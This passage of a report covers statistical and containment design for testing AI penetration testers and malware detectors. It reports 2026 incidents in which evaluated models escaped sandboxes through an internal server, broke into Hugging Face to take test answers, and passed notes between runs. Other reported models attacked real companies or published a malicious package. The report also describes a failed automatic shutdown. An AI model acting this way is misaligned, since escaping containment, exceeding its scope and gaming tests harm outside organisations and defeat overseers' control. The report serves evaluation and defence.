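The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equal tools to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350 runs per tool.

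| True success rates | Independent runs per tool |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |
| 60% and 70% | About 350 |
| 60% and 65% | About 1,470 |
| 90% and 95% | About 430 |

Researchers often use far fewer runs. With ten runs each, a tool with a 60% success rate would match or beat one with a 70% rate about 40% of the time.

Testers need fewer runs if they give both tools the same scenarios, because only the scenarios where the results differ help show which tool is better. If the better tool alone succeeds in 15% of scenarios and the weaker one alone in 5%, about 155 shared scenarios are enough.

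### Why repeating one scenario isn't enough

Suppose a tool always breaks into six of ten practice networks and never into the other four. Testers who run it 35 times on each network will get 350 results and a 60% success rate, but they will have tested only ten networks. A different ten might easily have given a success rate of 40% or 80%.

Most tools are less predictable than that, so repeats add some information. Statisticians estimate how much with this formula:

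effective number of runs = total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different scenarios) to 1 (always the same). With 35 runs on each of ten networks and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 350 runs give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The margin of error around a 60% score is then about 22 percentage points, compared with about five if all 350 runs were independent.

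Two or three repeats per scenario are still useful, but beyond that, testers learn more from a new scenario. New scenarios also cost the most. A run may cost $50 in model fees, while a new network may take an engineer weeks to build. Operators could cheaply change the names and passwords on an old network, but a tool that can break into one version will probably break into them all, so the copies are statistically close to repeats.

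Rare events need a different calculation. If a tool left its authorised scope in 1% of runs, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰). So 300 clean runs show that the rate is probably below 1%. In general, *n* clean runs give an upper limit on the rate of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level. A single violation in 300 runs raises that limit to about 1.6%. A firm running 2,000 tests a year with a tool whose true rate was 0.9% would still have about 18 violations a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

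### Checking the ranking in real organisations

The most convincing evidence for a test bed would come from running the same tools both there and in organisations that agree to take part. The operators would first write down how they expect the tools to rank, so that they couldn't change the prediction afterwards.

Testers can supply some of the ground truth that real networks lack. In a trial of detectors, authorised testers would launch harmless imitations of known attacks and record which ones each product caught. Two endpoint products on the same machine can interfere with each other, so each organisation would randomly assign one product to each machine. Ordinary work on those machines would also give a realistic count of false alarms.

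To evaluate AI penetration testers, each organisation would run all the tools in random order before fixing anything, and have people test the same systems. Experts would pool the valid findings and compare the tools by the share of the pool each one found.

The more tools the trial includes, the less likely a useless test bed is to predict their order by chance. Three tools can finish in only six orders, so it would predict the right one a sixth of the time. With five tools there are 120 possible orders, so it would get all five right less than 1% of the time, and would have at most one neighbouring pair swapped about 4% of the time (5/120). The trial should also include some mediocre tools, because if all of them are excellent, their order in the field may be largely luck.

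The number of organisations matters too. Suppose detector A beats detector B in the test bed and then in nine of ten hospitals. If the two were equally good, A would do that well only about 1% of the time. Winning in seven of ten would be weak evidence, since A would win in at least seven by luck about 17% of the time.

A test bed can also rank detectors correctly but give inaccurate scores. If three detectors score 90%, 80% and 70% in the test bed and 60%, 50% and 40% in hospitals, a buyer can trust the ranking but shouldn't expect the best detector to score 90% in a hospital. Organisations that volunteer are probably better run than most, so the results may not apply to neglected networks.

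The comparison is worth making because some plausible tests fail it. ARTEMIS and CyAgent, for example, performed about equally on the Cybench puzzles but very differently on the university network.

### Could another team get the same result?

Nichols and colleagues automated their trials so that they could run every product through the same experiment and add later products to the comparison. Automation makes results repeatable in one laboratory, but it also repeats any mistake in the design. A stronger check is for a second team to build the test bed from written instructions and run the same versions of the tools.

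The teams should agree in advance on how close their results have to be. If each team makes 350 independent runs of a tool that succeeds about 65% of the time, their scores will differ by more than seven percentage points by chance only 5% of the time. A wider gap suggests that some undocumented detail matters, perhaps the spending limit or the wording of the instructions.

Cloud products complicate this because the vendor may change them between the two tests. The vendor has to freeze a version, or the teams have to test in the same week. Secret attacks are also a problem, but the first team can share them with the second in confidence and publish them once it has stopped using them.

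### When tools under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with the models' usual refusals reduced. The test machines could not reach the internet directly, but they could install software through an internal server that had access. The models found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took solutions to the test from its database, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July.

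A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows how the test contributed to the incident. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models rarely gave up. They left notes for each other on the internal server, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among those 198. Most of the models involved already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring also checked their method.

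The notes would have ruined the statistics too. The sample-size formulas assume that runs are independent, and these runs were sharing discoveries.

OpenAI had software that could have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. A team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and the managers who dealt with a server outage in early July didn't know how significant that was. Engineers rebuilt the server and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July the models had found another way out.

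The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, the machines were online. In four runs, the models attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

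Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a test of 300 runs would have about a 1.3% chance of including a break-in. The runs were too varied for one in 23,500 to be any model's real failure rate, but operators can't establish containment from a few hundred runs without a break-in.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, during training. A research model that should have been using a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

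OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the company's second pause in three months. Meta has disclosed similar incidents during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The models' persistence is part of the problem. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a test environment, but a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways around them. A vendor may build its next AI penetration tester on such a model, and its customers will be paying partly for that persistence.

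### Barriers, alarms and a way to stop

As part of its response, OpenAI began redesigning its networks in August so that one compromised machine or service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a run needs. At that rate, monitoring a $50 test run would cost about $10, which most test beds could afford.

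After the most serious alerts, the August rules gave people 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm was false and expected them to pause the run if they couldn't. A tool that acts every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time, so a test bed should stop the run automatically and let people decide whether to restart it. A false alarm would then delay testing by a few hours. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes measures that let the company halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

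In October, OpenAI moved its most advanced training and evaluation to offline environments and had its strongest models attack their boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. An independent laboratory would find this test hard to copy, because it may not have a model as capable as the one it has to contain.

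OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration, because AI is harder to reason about than aircraft. Safety cases can fail. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that in its safety case before the September escape, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the escape, but detection is of little use if it doesn't stop the run.

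Operators of a test bed could write down each assumption of this kind and test it separately.

| Assumption | How to test it | Where it failed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools cannot reach outside systems | Attack the boundary from inside, before the test and after every change | OpenAI, July and September; Anthropic's tests with Irregular |
| Someone will notice an escape | Stage a harmless escape and time the alarm | OpenAI, July; Anthropic, April to July |
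| An alarm will stop the run | Trigger one during a real run | OpenAI, September |
| Runs cannot share information | Leave a marker in one run and look for it in others | OpenAI, July |

### Isolation against realism

Cutting a test off from the internet makes it safer but less realistic. A detector may lose half its detections without its vendor's cloud. An AI penetration tester may need to look up a flaw published last week, which a stored copy of the web won't contain. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that models' escape attempts are making it harder to evaluate them in isolated settings.

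Many AI penetration testers also rely on a model hosted on someone else's servers, so even a sealed test bed needs a connection to that model. The operators can use a gateway that carries only text between the model and the test machines. But OpenAI's internal server also served one narrow purpose and became the way out, so the gateway needs closer checking than anything else in the test bed. Running the model inside the test bed would be safer, though few vendors will hand over a copy.

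A test bed could use web addresses that standards bodies have reserved for tests and examples. An attack on one of these can't hit a real company, but the address gives a model good evidence that it is being tested. Operators could instead invent realistic names and register the matching addresses themselves, so that any stray attack reaches their own server.

Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of when the realism of internet access is worth the risk. Test beds should usually stay offline, because most of what makes a network realistic, such as its users, software and security settings, needs no internet connection. The field trials can cover the rest, with people monitoring them and the organisations' consent.

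### Does the model know it is a test?

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might stay within scope because its actions seem likely to be checked, or take risks because the systems seem fake. Either way, its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour on a customer's network.

In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. Before publishing the malicious package, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and continued anyway. The newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

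To check whether the tool behaves differently when it is told that a network is real, testers can say that the network belongs to a live customer in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and that it is a simulation in the other half. If the true rates of scope violations were 1% and 6%, about 210 runs in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. The tool may not accept what it is told, so testers should also search its logs for remarks about being tested. Finding none is weak evidence that it accepted the description, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

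For the main test, it is safer to tell the tool that every system is real and give it an exact list of what it may touch. If containment fails, a tool working on that assumption should be less likely to attack a stranger's server. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Some tools may refuse more steps as a result, but customers would see those refusals too.

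### A test plan for a detector

Suppose a group of hospitals is choosing between two endpoint detectors. The testers collect 900 malicious files that neither vendor has seen, three from each of 300 families. If the correlation *ρ* between results within a family is 0.5, the 900 files provide as much information as 450 independent ones, just enough to distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 95%.

| Measure | Test |
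|---|---|
| Recall | The 900 malicious files, with and without the vendor's cloud |
| False positive rate | 30,000 harmless files, including medical software and the hospitals' own scripts |
| False alarms about behaviour | Four weeks of simulated work, including bulk exports of records |
| Recall under attack | 100 of the malicious files, with budgets of 0, 10 and 100 tries each |
| Speed | Time from the start of each attack to the alarm and to the block |

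If a product raises no alarm on the 30,000 harmless files, its false positive rate is probably below one in 10,000. The 100 files in the adaptive test give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a very large drop in the detection rate.

As controls, the testers run each attack without any product before and after the test, as AMTSO recommends. They also include a signature-based product and a year-old version of one of the detectors, which should both score lower on new files. If the vendor lets them turn off the learned model, they repeat part of the test without it. They then check the ranking in ten hospitals, where both products run for three months without blocking anything while authorised testers launch 20 harmless imitation attacks against each.

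The vendors may retrain their models every week, so the testers run a shorter test each month with about 450 new files from as many families as possible. They repeat the full test if recall falls by five points, if false alarms clearly rise, or if the alarm threshold, the cloud service or the code that opens files changes. At a 5% error rate, a monthly test will show a change that isn't there about once every 20 months, so the testers first check any apparent change by repeating the monthly test with different files.

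The report should disclose:

- the version, settings and connection of each product, and the dates of the test;
- where the attacks came from, and whether either vendor could have seen them;
- the counts behind every percentage, including crashed runs and attacks that the testers threw out;
- the precision to expect at the hospitals' own estimated share of malicious files;
- who paid, and whether a vendor saw the results or the attacks early.

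### A test plan for an AI penetration tester

Suppose a council is choosing between two AI penetration testers. The test bed's staff build 36 practice networks that differ in layout and software, each with about 20 known weaknesses, and run both products three times on each network. The main measure is the difference in recall, the share of known weaknesses each product finds. If a pilot shows that this difference varies between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average gap of ten points takes about 31 networks (7.85 × 20² / 10²). The other five networks are a margin for the small sample.

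Each product also gets three runs on each of four fully patched networks with no known weaknesses. A good tool should report that it found nothing serious and stop. The test should never reward a tool only for continuing, given what happened with OpenAI's unsolved tasks. Finally, each product does 180 short exercises that test whether it stays in scope, for instance by leaving a password for a forbidden machine where the product will find it. If none of a product's 300 runs (108 + 12 + 180) contains a violation, its violation rate is probably below about 1% for this mix of exercises, though that estimate is slightly optimistic because some runs repeat the same network.

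The testers run each product as its vendor sells it, with the usual safeguards, spending limit and human help. They match its reports to the list of known weaknesses and calculate precision and recall for single runs and for all three together. They also record:

- the full cost per valid finding, including the time people spend supervising and checking;
- every machine the tool touched outside its scope, and what it did there;
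- outages, and private records displayed;
- how quickly the tool stops when someone tells it to.

For comparison, they run an ordinary scanner, run the same control software with an older model, and pay experienced people to test ten of the networks. They change names and passwords before every run.

They also run the underlying models a few times without the products' safeguards, to learn what the barriers must withstand. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A model that escaped once in 300 runs without safeguards might therefore escape once in 30,000 runs as a product, and 300 runs of the product would almost certainly show no escape.

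Before the first run, the operators test the four containment assumptions. If any tool reaches an outside system, all runs stop, and only a named person who isn't responsible for the test's schedule can restart them.

The vendor must tell the testers when it changes the model, control software, tools, safeguards, spending limit or level of supervision. Any of these changes leads to a re-test, as does a scope violation on a real customer's network. At $50 a run, repeating all 300 runs would cost about $15,000 in model fees, probably much less than it cost to build the networks. The testers should replace some of the networks each year, because vendors will learn from the old ones.

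The report should give the exact instructions, the spending limit, the minutes of human help and the result of every run, including any that were cut short. It should state which types of weakness each product missed and how many real weaknesses the products found that were not on the list. It should also disclose any escape, however harmless, and whether the testers told the owners of the systems it reached. Other laboratories may be using the same gateway, and Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had published one.
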